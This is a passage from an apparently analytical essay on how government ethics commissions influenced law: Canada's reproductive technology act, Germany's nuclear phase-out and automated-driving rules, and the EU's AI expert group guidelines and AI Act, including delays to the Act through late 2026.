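The Act closely matches the commission's recommendations, but this is better evidence that they were adopted than that the commission influenced Parliament. Four of the judges thought Parliament had enacted the outright bans in response to what it took to be an existing consensus. Canada would probably have banned reproductive cloning after the news about Dolly the sheep in 1997 even without the commission, and the 14-day limit was already familiar from abroad. The evidence of influence is stronger for the national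 regulator, because the same judges found that Parliament had meant to carry out the commission's recommendation. Britain already had such a body, but a federal licensing agency was a much less obvious choice in Canada. This part of the Act, which owed the most to the commission, mostly failed.

### Why it took more than ten years

The commission's internal conflict may have made it easier for the government to delay. By 1993 the commission had few allies left to press ministers for action, and the government went back to consulting people the commission had already heard, though ministers would have had to consult the provinces in any case. But there is little sign that the conflict turned the government against the recommendations. Ministers never rejected the report, and the law they eventually passed followed it closely.

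The number of recommendations explains even less. The commissioners had put two of the 293 first, which gave a minister a place to start, and most of the others needed no federal law. The government also showed in 1996 that it could separate the bans from everything else.

Jurisdiction is a better explanation for the delay in creating the regulator. The Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies had warned that letting jurisdictional arrangements delay a response would be a "mistake of enormous proportions", and Quebec's victory showed that the obstacle was real. But jurisdiction does not explain why the bans took until 2004. Quebec accepted them as valid criminal law, so Parliament could have passed them in the 1990s and argued about licensing later.

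Changes of government mattered less than one might expect. The Liberals won power three weeks before the commissioners signed their report, so the ministers who received it had not asked for it. The Liberals then governed until the Act passed. Elections and the ends of sessions killed several bills, but the last of these interruptions caused a delay of only a few months. In the longest gap, the government had no bill of its own before Parliament for five years, from the death of C-47 in 1997 until it introduced C-56 in 2002. It spent part of that time designing a regulator that might survive a constitutional challenge. The rest of the delay seems to reflect low priority, and ministers never had to explain it because they had no duty to respond.

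## Germany's ethics commissions on nuclear power and automated driving

In 2011 the German parliament, the Bundestag, voted to give up nuclear power one month after an ethics commission recommended it, whereas Canada's Parliament took more than ten years to act on its Royal Commission's report. The faster vote may not mean that the German commission had more influence, because the government had taken the oldest reactors off the grid before the commission first met. A later German commission, on automated driving, dealt with a narrower question, and its effect on the law is easier to trace.

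### From longer reactor lifetimes to the phase-out law

Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades. As the Jacques Delors Institute (2025) recounts, a report published in 1980 set out ways to do without oil and nuclear power, and its title, *Energiewende* ("energy turnaround"), later became the name of German energy policy. The Green Party grew, and the two main parties became more critical of nuclear power, especially after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to limit the lifetimes of the reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats then changed course twice in less than a year:

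- **October 2010:** The Bundestag extended the lifetimes of the country's seventeen reactors by an average of twelve years.
- **11 March 2011:** An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.
- **14–15 March:** Merkel suspended the extension for three months and, with the state governments, took the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth, Krümmel, was already idle.
- **27 March:** The Christian Democrats lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens.
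- **4 April–28 May:** The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply did its work.
- **30 May:** In the early hours, the coalition's leaders agreed to end nuclear power by 2022. The commission presented its report later that day.
- **30 June:** The Bundestag passed the phase-out law by 513 votes to 79.
- **6 August:** The law took effect. It closed the eight idle reactors for good and set a closing date for each of the other nine.

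The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022 but ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Who sat on the energy commission

The government asked the commission to consider the ethical basis for a decision on energy and left engineering questions to the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing body of experts. That body reported in mid-May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been.

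The ethics commission had seventeen members, three of them women. Klaus Töpfer, a former Christian Democratic environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who headed the German Research Foundation, co-chaired it. The other members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, former politicians from several parties, the head of the chemical company BASF, the leader of the mining, chemical and energy union, and a philosopher. Three others were social scientists who had written about risk or environmental policy. One of them, Ulrich Beck, had become known for the idea of the "risk society".

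Merkel appointed no nuclear power executives, reactor engineers, Green politicians or environmental group leaders to the commission. People from the energy industry and the environmental movement could speak at a public hearing on 28 April, but they had no say in the conclusions. Leaving out both operators and campaigners made it much easier to reach a unanimous report, but it also meant that no member could check claims about reactors using first-hand knowledge of the industry.

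### Risks that cannot be weighed

In *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risks of nuclear power, but not the risks themselves. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, nobody could say for weeks how far the damage would spread, and the wave was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for. The commission then set out two ways of thinking about such a disaster, "categorical rejection" and "relativising assessment".

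People who categorically reject nuclear power think that nobody should weigh a nuclear disaster against the benefits of electricity. They object to the usual formula for risk, which multiplies the damage by its probability. Suppose one energy source kills one person every year, while another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. The formula gives one expected death a year for both, although the second could destroy a region.

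They object partly because engineers can calculate probabilities only for the accidents they have assumed, such as a wave up to a certain height, and the worst accidents fall outside those assumptions. People learn from failures of roads and buildings and improve the rules, but no society can accept learning about nuclear disasters that way. The objection is also moral, because the damage could reach people far away and generations not yet born, and nobody has the right to ask them to bear it.

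On the comparative view, every large technology carries some risk, including dams, coal plants and wind turbines, so the right method is to compare all the effects of each option over its whole life and how probable they are. The result can differ between countries and periods, so one country may reasonably keep its reactors while another closes them. Members who took this view thought that, in Germany in 2011, renewable energy and greater efficiency could replace nuclear power at lower risk.

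Each group made a concession, though neither persuaded the other and the commission did not claim to have resolved the conflict. Those who preferred comparison accepted that it can be rational to give a huge disaster more weight than the formula does, and those who rejected nuclear power outright accepted that society must consider the consequences of giving it up. All seventeen members could then agree that the reactors should close as soon as less risky sources could replace them, which they thought possible within ten years.

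The agreement is clever, but it fits the comparative view better than the categorical one. If the risk of a disaster cannot be weighed against other harms, it is hard to justify running nine reactors for another decade while replacements are built, because that means weighing the risk against the harm of a power shortage.

For those who compared energy sources, the argument for closing the reactors depended on what would replace them. The commission also judged fossil fuels favourably, though with less confidence, provided Germany still met its climate targets. But by most estimates coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even counting accidents. The comparative argument was therefore strong if wind and solar power replaced the reactors, but weak if coal plants ran for longer.

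### Did the commission cause the exit?

The commission is very unlikely to have caused the decision, because Merkel had suspended her own policy three weeks before the members met, and her party had already lost votes over it. The members observed that many Germans had stopped asking whether to give up nuclear power and were asking "Withdrawal sooner or later?" A paper from the same year by the campaign group Greenpeace, *Der Atomausstieg bis 2015 ist machbar* ("The nuclear exit by 2015 is feasible"), also describes a dispute about when the last reactor would close.

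Under the 2000 agreement, Germany's last reactors would probably have closed in the early 2020s. The 2011 law therefore put the country back on roughly the timetable it had followed until autumn 2010.

The commission more plausibly shaped the terms of the phase-out. It recommended closing the eight idle reactors permanently and completing the phase-out within a decade. The law closed those reactors and set a final deadline about a year and a half later than the commission had recommended. But the government had already shown that the country could manage without the eight reactors, and any government returning to the earlier timetable would have arrived at a similar date.

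The recommendations that were more clearly the commission's own had less effect on policy. The commission wanted an annual review to decide when each plant should close, so that the exit could speed up or slow down, but the law fixed the dates in advance. It also proposed a national forum for public debate and an independent parliamentary representative to oversee the energy transition. According to the German science news service idw, the government appointed an independent expert commission in 2011 to monitor the transition, but this gave the task to advisers rather than to someone answerable to parliament.

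The commission was probably most useful as political cover. Christian Democrats who had voted for longer reactor lifetimes in October had to vote for a nuclear exit in June. The report let them do so without admitting that the anti-nuclear movement had been right, because the commission's members had said explicitly that one need not oppose nuclear power in principle to support the exit. The head of BASF and a union leader had also signed the report, which made it harder to dismiss as hostile to industry. This may have widened the majority, though the Social Democrats and Greens already wanted an exit.

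The three-month moratorium also helped. It would expire in mid-June, so the government had to act soon whatever the commission advised, and ministers could not set the report aside. The American commission on fetal research had benefited from a similar deadline in 1975.

### The commission on automated driving

In 2016, German transport minister Alexander Dobrindt appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, though no disaster had prompted it. Carmakers were developing vehicles that could steer and brake by themselves, and somebody had to decide what the software should do when a crash was unavoidable. Two years later, Germany set up a Data Ethics Commission to consider algorithms more generally.

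Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission on automated driving. It first met on 30 September 2016, according to the transport ministry's English edition of its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). The members held five full meetings, questioned outside experts and rode in test vehicles. Five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm, data, the relation between people and machines, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software.

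Unlike the energy commission, this one had members from the industry concerned. One sat on the board of Daimler and another was head of research and development at Volkswagen. Others were philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the ADAC motoring club and the head of the national federation of consumer organisations. Only one member was a woman, and nobody represented pedestrians or cyclists, who are the most vulnerable in a collision with a car.

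Di Fabio and Dobrindt presented the report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Germany's first law on automated driving took effect the next day, so the report cannot have influenced it. In August the cabinet adopted a plan to put the report's rules into practice, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

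The twenty rules fall into these groups:

- **Whether to allow the technology (rules 1–6).** The state should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising at all. Using the technology may one day be a moral duty, but a legal obligation to use it would be questionable.
- **Unavoidable crashes (7–9).** Human life comes before animals and property. Nobody can write a program that settles every choice between one life and another, so an independent public agency should study accidents and draw lessons from them.
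- **Responsibility and public information (10–12).** Responsibility shifts from drivers towards manufacturers, operators and the authorities. Manufacturers must keep improving systems they have already sold.
- **Networks and data (13–15).** Central control of traffic is questionable if it could lead to total surveillance. Vehicle owners and users decide who gets their data.
- **People and machines (16–20).** It must always be clear who is in control. A car should hardly ever need to hand over suddenly to its driver, and in an emergency it must reach a safe condition by itself.

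### Rule 9 and the number of victims

The ninth and best-known rule forbids software to choose between people in an unavoidable accident by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Nobody could, for example, program a car to hit an old man to spare a child. The rule also forbids anyone to "offset victims against one another", but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

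The commission's ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict its permission to reduce injuries. The ban followed a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commissioners thought a general program to reduce injuries was different because a programmer does not know who will be in the crash. They compared it to vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk in advance.

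For example, a car might have to hit either three people on one side of the road or one person on the other, with each of the four equally likely to be in any of the four places. Each person's chance of being hit is three in four if the software always hits the larger group, and one in four if it always hits the smaller group. Before they know where they will be standing, all four have reason to prefer the software that hits the smaller group.

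The argument works only if the program reduces everyone's risk equally, as the commission required. Real traffic may not meet that condition. Cyclists often ride alone, while bus passengers travel in groups, so a program that always spared the larger group would put more of the danger on cyclists. Cyclists could reasonably object to that program even before a particular crash.

The members did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, but they thought the answer might be different if everyone involved was already in danger and the only question was how many could be saved. That seems to be true when a car cannot stop before reaching two groups in its path, but not when it swerves onto the pavement and kills a bystander who was previously safe. The commission could not fully agree on this and recommended further study. Manufacturers therefore had clear instructions on age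 and gender, but not on the number of victims, which sensors can probably judge more easily.

### From the rules to the 2021 law

In 2021 Germany passed a law on vehicles that can drive without a human driver in areas approved by the authorities. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside and approve certain manoeuvres. The law added three requirements for crashes to the Road Traffic Act, whose official text is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They are set beside the commission's rules below:

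| Commission, 2017 | Law, 2021 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 5: prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and design vehicles so that dilemmas do not arise | (a) The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm | The law omits the commission's examples, such as better brakes, sensors and roads |
| Rule 7: human life has top priority, and vehicles must accept damage to animals or property to prevent personal injury | (b) The system must consider the importance of different legal interests, with human life ranked highest | The law does not mention animals or property, or say where injury ranks |
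| Rule 9: no distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | (c) When a danger to human life is unavoidable, no further weighting by personal characteristics | The law gives no examples and covers only danger to life, while the rule covers every unavoidable accident |
| Rule 9: no offsetting of victims | No equivalent | Omitted |
| Rule 9: programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | No equivalent | Omitted |
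| Rule 9: those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | No equivalent in the crash requirements | Elsewhere, the law makes a vehicle refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger bystanders or other road users |

The German government (Bundesregierung) wrote in the explanatory notes to its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), that the crash requirements were meant to implement the ethics commission's main finding, and it cited rule 7 by number. The notes also repeat the commission's examples of personal features, which should help a court interpret the bill's shorter text. The Bundestag's transport committee made many changes to the bill, such as letting passengers switch the vehicle off, but it left the three crash requirements unchanged, as shown in its report, the *Beschlussempfehlung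 und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021).

This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the nuclear case, though it doesn't show that the law would have been different without the commission. The government also relied on the constitution's protection of human dignity and life, and its lawyers might have reached the same ban on their own. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the commission's code largely reflected the Constitutional Court's positions. Without the commission, ministers might have left crashes to manufacturers and the courts, so the report's most likely effect is that the law addresses the subject at all.

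Kriebitz and his co-authors also criticise what the law leaves out. One of them, Christoph Lütge, had been a member of the commission and was partly defending his own work, but the law does leave these questions open. It does not define "personal characteristic", and they ask whether crossing the road illegally counts as one. It also does not settle whether a car may take the number of victims into account. They think the law probably follows the commission and the court in refusing to offset lives against each other. A manufacturer could answer that the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so the wording does not forbid counting. Kriebitz and his co-authors want public authorities to decide, because companies lack the legitimacy to do so.

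Rules of this kind are easier to pass before anyone has a product that breaks them, and Germany's rules placed little burden on the industry at first. When the government evaluated the 2017 law, it told the Bundestag that no car with the automated functions the law allowed had yet been registered in Germany. British scientists had likewise accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research when they could not yet keep embryos alive that long.

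### Are crash dilemmas a distraction?

Many engineers find the debate about choosing victims unhelpful. They argue that a car is rarely limited to two deadly options, that it would rarely have enough information to compare them, and that braking hard is nearly always the best response. They think the time philosophers, journalists and ministers spent on whether a car should hit an old woman or a child would have been better spent on sensors, software faults, hacking and the moment when a tired driver has to take back control.

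The criticism applies more to the public debate than to the commission. Only three of the twenty rules deal mainly with unavoidable crashes, and rule 5 calls for designs that prevent such situations. The members also admitted that no existing system could predict the consequences of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases assume. The law, too, deals far more with licences, supervision, data and safe stopping than with dilemmas. Still, the unresolved question about numbers took up effort that could have gone into more concrete standards for ordinary safety, such as how much safer than a human driver a car must be before the state licenses it.

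Supporters of the crash rules reply that even very rare events require a decision, because some will happen across millions of vehicles and the software will do something whether or not anyone has thought about it. A ban on distinguishing between people by age or gender is also easy to adopt and reassures people who might otherwise refuse to share the road with such cars.

The better reply is that similar choices arise in ordinary driving. Kriebitz and colleagues describe a car choosing its distance from cyclists and trucks. Moving away from one side brings it closer to the other, which shifts a little risk between people even if nobody is ever hit. A car that always drove closer to the side with fewer people would be counting potential victims on every journey. Neither the commission nor the Bundestag decided whether this is allowed.

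## The European Union's expert group on AI and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission, the executive body that proposes the European Union's laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Like Germany's commission on automated driving, the group included people from the industry it was writing about, but in this group they held half the seats. The group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law that covers many of the same topics. The Act also bans some uses of AI that the group had discussed forbidding but listed only as concerns.

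### The group and its two tasks

The expert group was an ad hoc commission with 52 members from 28 countries, 44 per cent of them women. It had to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. Under its mandate, the recommendations were to "feed into the policy development process", according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission had no duty to respond to them.

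The expert group could draw on a statement on AI published in March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing council that advises the European Commission. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called this statement the cornerstone of the guidelines to come. The council's members were academics who specialised in ethics. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argues that turning principles into practical steps required a wider range of people, including engineers, lawyers, companies, trade unions and consumer groups. She coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she was partly explaining her own employer's choices.

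In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted the group's members by background. Twenty-three came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and trade associations brought the industry total to 26. Ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to a trade association with a seat, and had the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. By comparison, Congress had kept researchers in a minority on the American National Commission.

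The group worked quickly. It published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments in six weeks, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. To finish on time, it had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018. After presenting the guidelines, it had less than three months for the policy recommendations, which were due in June. The European Commission lists 33 recommendations. The group then tested its guidelines with companies and public bodies, and finished in July 2020 with a revised checklist.

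### The seven requirements

The guidelines describe "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. They name four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People should be able to make their own informed decisions, and somebody should be able to supervise the system and intervene.
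- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system should be accurate and reliable, resist attacks, and have a fallback plan when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Developers should protect personal data, control access to it and check its quality.
- **Transparency.** Developers should record how they built the system, be able to explain its decisions, and tell people that they are dealing with a machine.
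- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and its developers should consult those it affects.
- **Societal and environmental wellbeing.** Developers should consider energy use and the effects on society and democracy.
- **Accountability.** Auditors should be able to examine the system, and people it harms should have a way to get redress.

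A long list of questions helps developers check their own work. Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines much more concrete than earlier codes, although it remained unclear how a company should explain a decision that researchers did not yet know how to explain. Nobody who ignored the guidelines faced a penalty.

### The red lines and the charge of "ethics washing"

The group had asked two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed "red lines" that included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that hides the fact that it is AI.

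Metzinger says industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. By the December draft, the forbidden uses had become "critical concerns". Microsoft publicly welcomed this wording, according to Wired's *Como las Empresas de Tecnología están configurando las reglas*, a reprint of a 2019 article. In *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for a European Parliament panel the following March, Metzinger wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that industry had dominated the guidelines.

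He was right that the final text prohibits no particular use, but not everything in it is negotiable. The guidelines say that some fundamental rights are absolute and cannot be balanced against other interests. They also tell developers not to proceed with a system in its planned form if they can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off. These are real limits, but each developer decides when they apply, and a company that wants to sell a product will usually find an acceptable trade-off. A list of forbidden uses would have taken that decision away from developers.

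Metzinger called the wider practice "ethics washing". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports that he meant companies fund and organise ethical debates to look as if they are acting while they delay regulation. He thought governments did this too. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world. In extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them a compromise "of which I am not proud" and says only the next European Commission could realistically draw red lines.

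Other members disagreed about whether industry had too much influence:

- Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, agreed with Metzinger. She said that industry members had played down the risks, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had helped to get the term "red lines" removed.
- Bonefeld-Dahl declined to discuss this with Klöver and Fanta, but told Wired that the work had been balanced. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised the variety of the group's members.
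- Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a seat, said that it had objected to industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Access Now itself received money from technology companies, as *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* points out.

Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner responsible, called the guidelines "a solid foundation based on EU values", according to the Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. But the Commission refused a request for the group members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check whether members had declared any conflicts of interest.

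The members did not simply divide into companies and ethicists. Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the red lines. Two of the group's academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to leave over a section on long-term risks, which Metzinger and others had drafted to cover machines that might one day escape human control or become conscious. Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on texts for the guidelines, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The section was reduced to a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. According to Smuha, the public comments were just as divided. The footnote named nobody and gave no arguments, whereas the Warnock Committee had printed its dissents with the dissenters' names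 and reasons.

### From guidelines to law

If the guidelines were meant to replace regulation, they failed. Three months after they appeared, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. She missed that deadline, but in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that sets out options for a law. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

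Some members of the expert group saw the White Paper as proof that nobody had listened to them. Two of the group's philosophers, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, complained in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* that officials had written the White Paper without the group's direct input, had not waited for its final results and had not even sent it a copy. The group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics had disappeared. The two philosophers concluded that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

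They were too pessimistic about the guidelines. The White Paper drew on comments about the seven requirements, found that existing law in many industries did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, and proposed legal requirements on all three. In the notes to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested.

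The similarity is clear in the adopted Act, which places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or help decide who gets public benefits.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest duties for high-risk systems in the 2024 Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to supervise, override and stop the system. Article 27: public bodies and some companies must assess its effects on fundamental rights | The assessment covers only some users |
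| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data used to train and test the system | Privacy is mostly left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11–13: technical documents, automatic records and instructions for use | Most of the information goes to regulators and to organisations using the system |
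| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checking data for bias. Article 16: accessibility | Consulting affected people is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No direct equivalent | Article 95 encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Articles 17, 43, 72 and 73: quality management, checks before sale, monitoring afterwards and reports of serious incidents | The Act is much more detailed |

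Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, names the 2019 guidelines, lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", and encourages developers to follow them when designing AI. This proves only that legislators knew about the guidelines. The European Commission's statement that it derived its requirements from them is better evidence of influence, although officials have a motive to present a law as the product of expert advice and long testing.

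The guidelines probably mattered most for human oversight and traceability, where the White Paper had found gaps in the law, and less for privacy, which the EU already regulated strictly. Even on oversight, it is hard to say what would have happened without the group. The European Group on Ethics and many other bodies had recommended similar principles, so officials could have used those instead. The expert group added a version that companies had helped to write and had tried out, which made it harder for them to call the same requirements impractical once they became law.

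### What came from elsewhere

The Act takes most of its structure from product safety law. For decades, EU law has required manufacturers of goods such as toys and medical devices to check that a product meets basic requirements and to put a CE mark on it before they sell it. Industry standards spell out the technical details, and regulators presume that a product that meets the standards complies with the law. The AI Act applies the same system to software. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs such checks, or because its use appears on a separate list. Companies can usually check systems in the second group themselves, without an outside inspector.

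The guidelines applied the same seven requirements to all AI and did not specify which systems needed the most control. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, who disliked much of the White Paper, considered mandatory checks before sale its strongest proposal. They objected to its simple division into high-risk and low-risk AI, because anything that officials did not label high-risk could enter Europe with few controls.

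Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed a finer scale. The interior and justice ministries had set up this sixteen-member ad hoc commission in 2018, and in October 2019 it recommended an EU regulation with five levels of risk:

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm would need no special rules.
2. Those with some potential for harm would face duties such as transparency.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm could require approval before use.
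4. Serious potential for harm could require continuous monitoring by the authorities.
5. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm would be banned, wholly or in part.

The White Paper mentioned this scheme but did not adopt it. The 2021 proposal came closer, dividing AI into prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems that need only transparency, and everything else, but it had no separate level for continuous monitoring. The Data Ethics Commission may well have influenced this change, but the expert group's own policy recommendations had also called for risk-based rules, and risk levels are common in safety law. The evidence does not show how much each source contributed.

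The rules on general-purpose AI came later still. The 2021 proposal classified a system mainly by its intended purpose, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose. National governments had already begun to add such systems to their version of the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed specific duties for the companies that develop the underlying models. *Byte by byte* (2023), published by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping such duties out.

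That judgement was premature, because the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, including frontier AI. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The risks named in Recital 110 include losing control of a model that does not do what people intended. The expert group had reduced a similar concern to a footnote in 2019, so its advice on this subject was a poor guide to what legislators would want five years later.

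### Why the prohibitions returned

Two of the red lines that the group had dropped became at least partial bans in the Act:

| Proposed red line | 2019 guidelines | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Listed as a concern | Public and private bodies may not use social scores to treat people badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did |
| Automatic identification by face | Listed as a concern | Police may not identify people live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim |
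| AI that hides what it is | Listed as a concern | Legal, but developers must usually make sure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Listed as a concern | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group itself had already asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI. Its guidelines, published eleven weeks earlier, had only expressed concern about the practice. This suggests that some members objected less to a ban than to putting one in voluntary guidelines for developers. Such guidelines could not have stopped a government from scoring its citizens, so it made more sense to recommend a ban to legislators.

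The decision-makers had also changed. Officials and elected politicians wrote the Act, and they did not need the agreement of 26 industry representatives. They also faced pressure from civil society organisations, which in early 2021, before the European Commission published its proposal, called for legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI. UNI Europa's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* reproduces their statement. The Data Ethics Commission had already provided an official precedent for banning the highest level of risk.

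Some of the bans also cost companies little. Few European companies made money from scoring citizens, just as no carmaker was selling driverless cars when Germany adopted its rules for crashes. Face recognition was harder to ban because police forces already wanted to use it. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on its live use in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions. Parliament had more success with other bans. The final Act forbids most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and it forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

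Metzinger was therefore right that the next European Commission would have to decide what to ban. His list may have helped, since it kept its subjects in the guidelines as concerns and probably made the June recommendation easier to make. But the bans on social scoring and face recognition had many other supporters, and the expert group deserves little credit for them because it had avoided recommending them in its best-known document.

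### The Act in late 2026

The EU began applying the Act in stages, then postponed the part closest to the guidelines because companies and regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European Commission asked two standards bodies in 2023 to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

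Legislators responded with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date they apply |
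|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Prohibitions added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety checks | 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |

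According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments simplified obligations for smaller organisations but also added restrictions on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts the sexual abuse of children.

If the Act is seen as a binding version of the guidelines, its provisions are taking effect in an odd order. As of December 2026, the bans, which the group had avoided in its guidelines, already apply, and so do the rules on general-purpose models, which it had not foreseen. The duties in Articles 9 to 15 come most directly from the guidelines, but companies do not yet have to obey them. If the new dates hold, those duties will start to apply more than eight years after the group published the guidelines.

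Critics disagree about whether the problem is the delay or the rules themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has delayed the rules without correcting them. Supporters of the requirements worry instead that a law postponed once can be postponed again or weakened. The missing standards were a practical problem, but the new dates also give companies more than a year to lobby for further changes.

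### The joint statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, another permanent body that advises the European Commission, issued a joint statement on AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough for increasingly capable and autonomous systems. They ask the EU not to compromise its existing legislation and to enforce the AI Act despite "external pressures".

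In the statement, the advisers propose letting low-risk uses of AI develop faster, while requiring stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate models without depending on the companies that develop them, most of which are not European. They recommend continuous monitoring and reports on accidents and near misses, so that regulators can learn from failures.

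Some of this would require more than enforcing the current Act. Regulators need money, computing power and skilled staff to check companies' claims independently. The term "human oversight" is also imprecise. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds each. She can change any placement, but she cannot see what information the ranking left out, and the applicants have no say. An authority could record this as human oversight even though it protects nobody.

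The advisers acted too late to influence the 2026 amendments, which had become law months earlier. They can still affect how strictly the EU enforces the Act and whether it postpones the high-risk rules again. On its news page, the European Commission described a joint statement by the two groups as an unusual step. The Commission does not seem to have published a formal reply by early December, and it has no legal duty to give one.

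## The US security commission on AI and California's frontier AI working group

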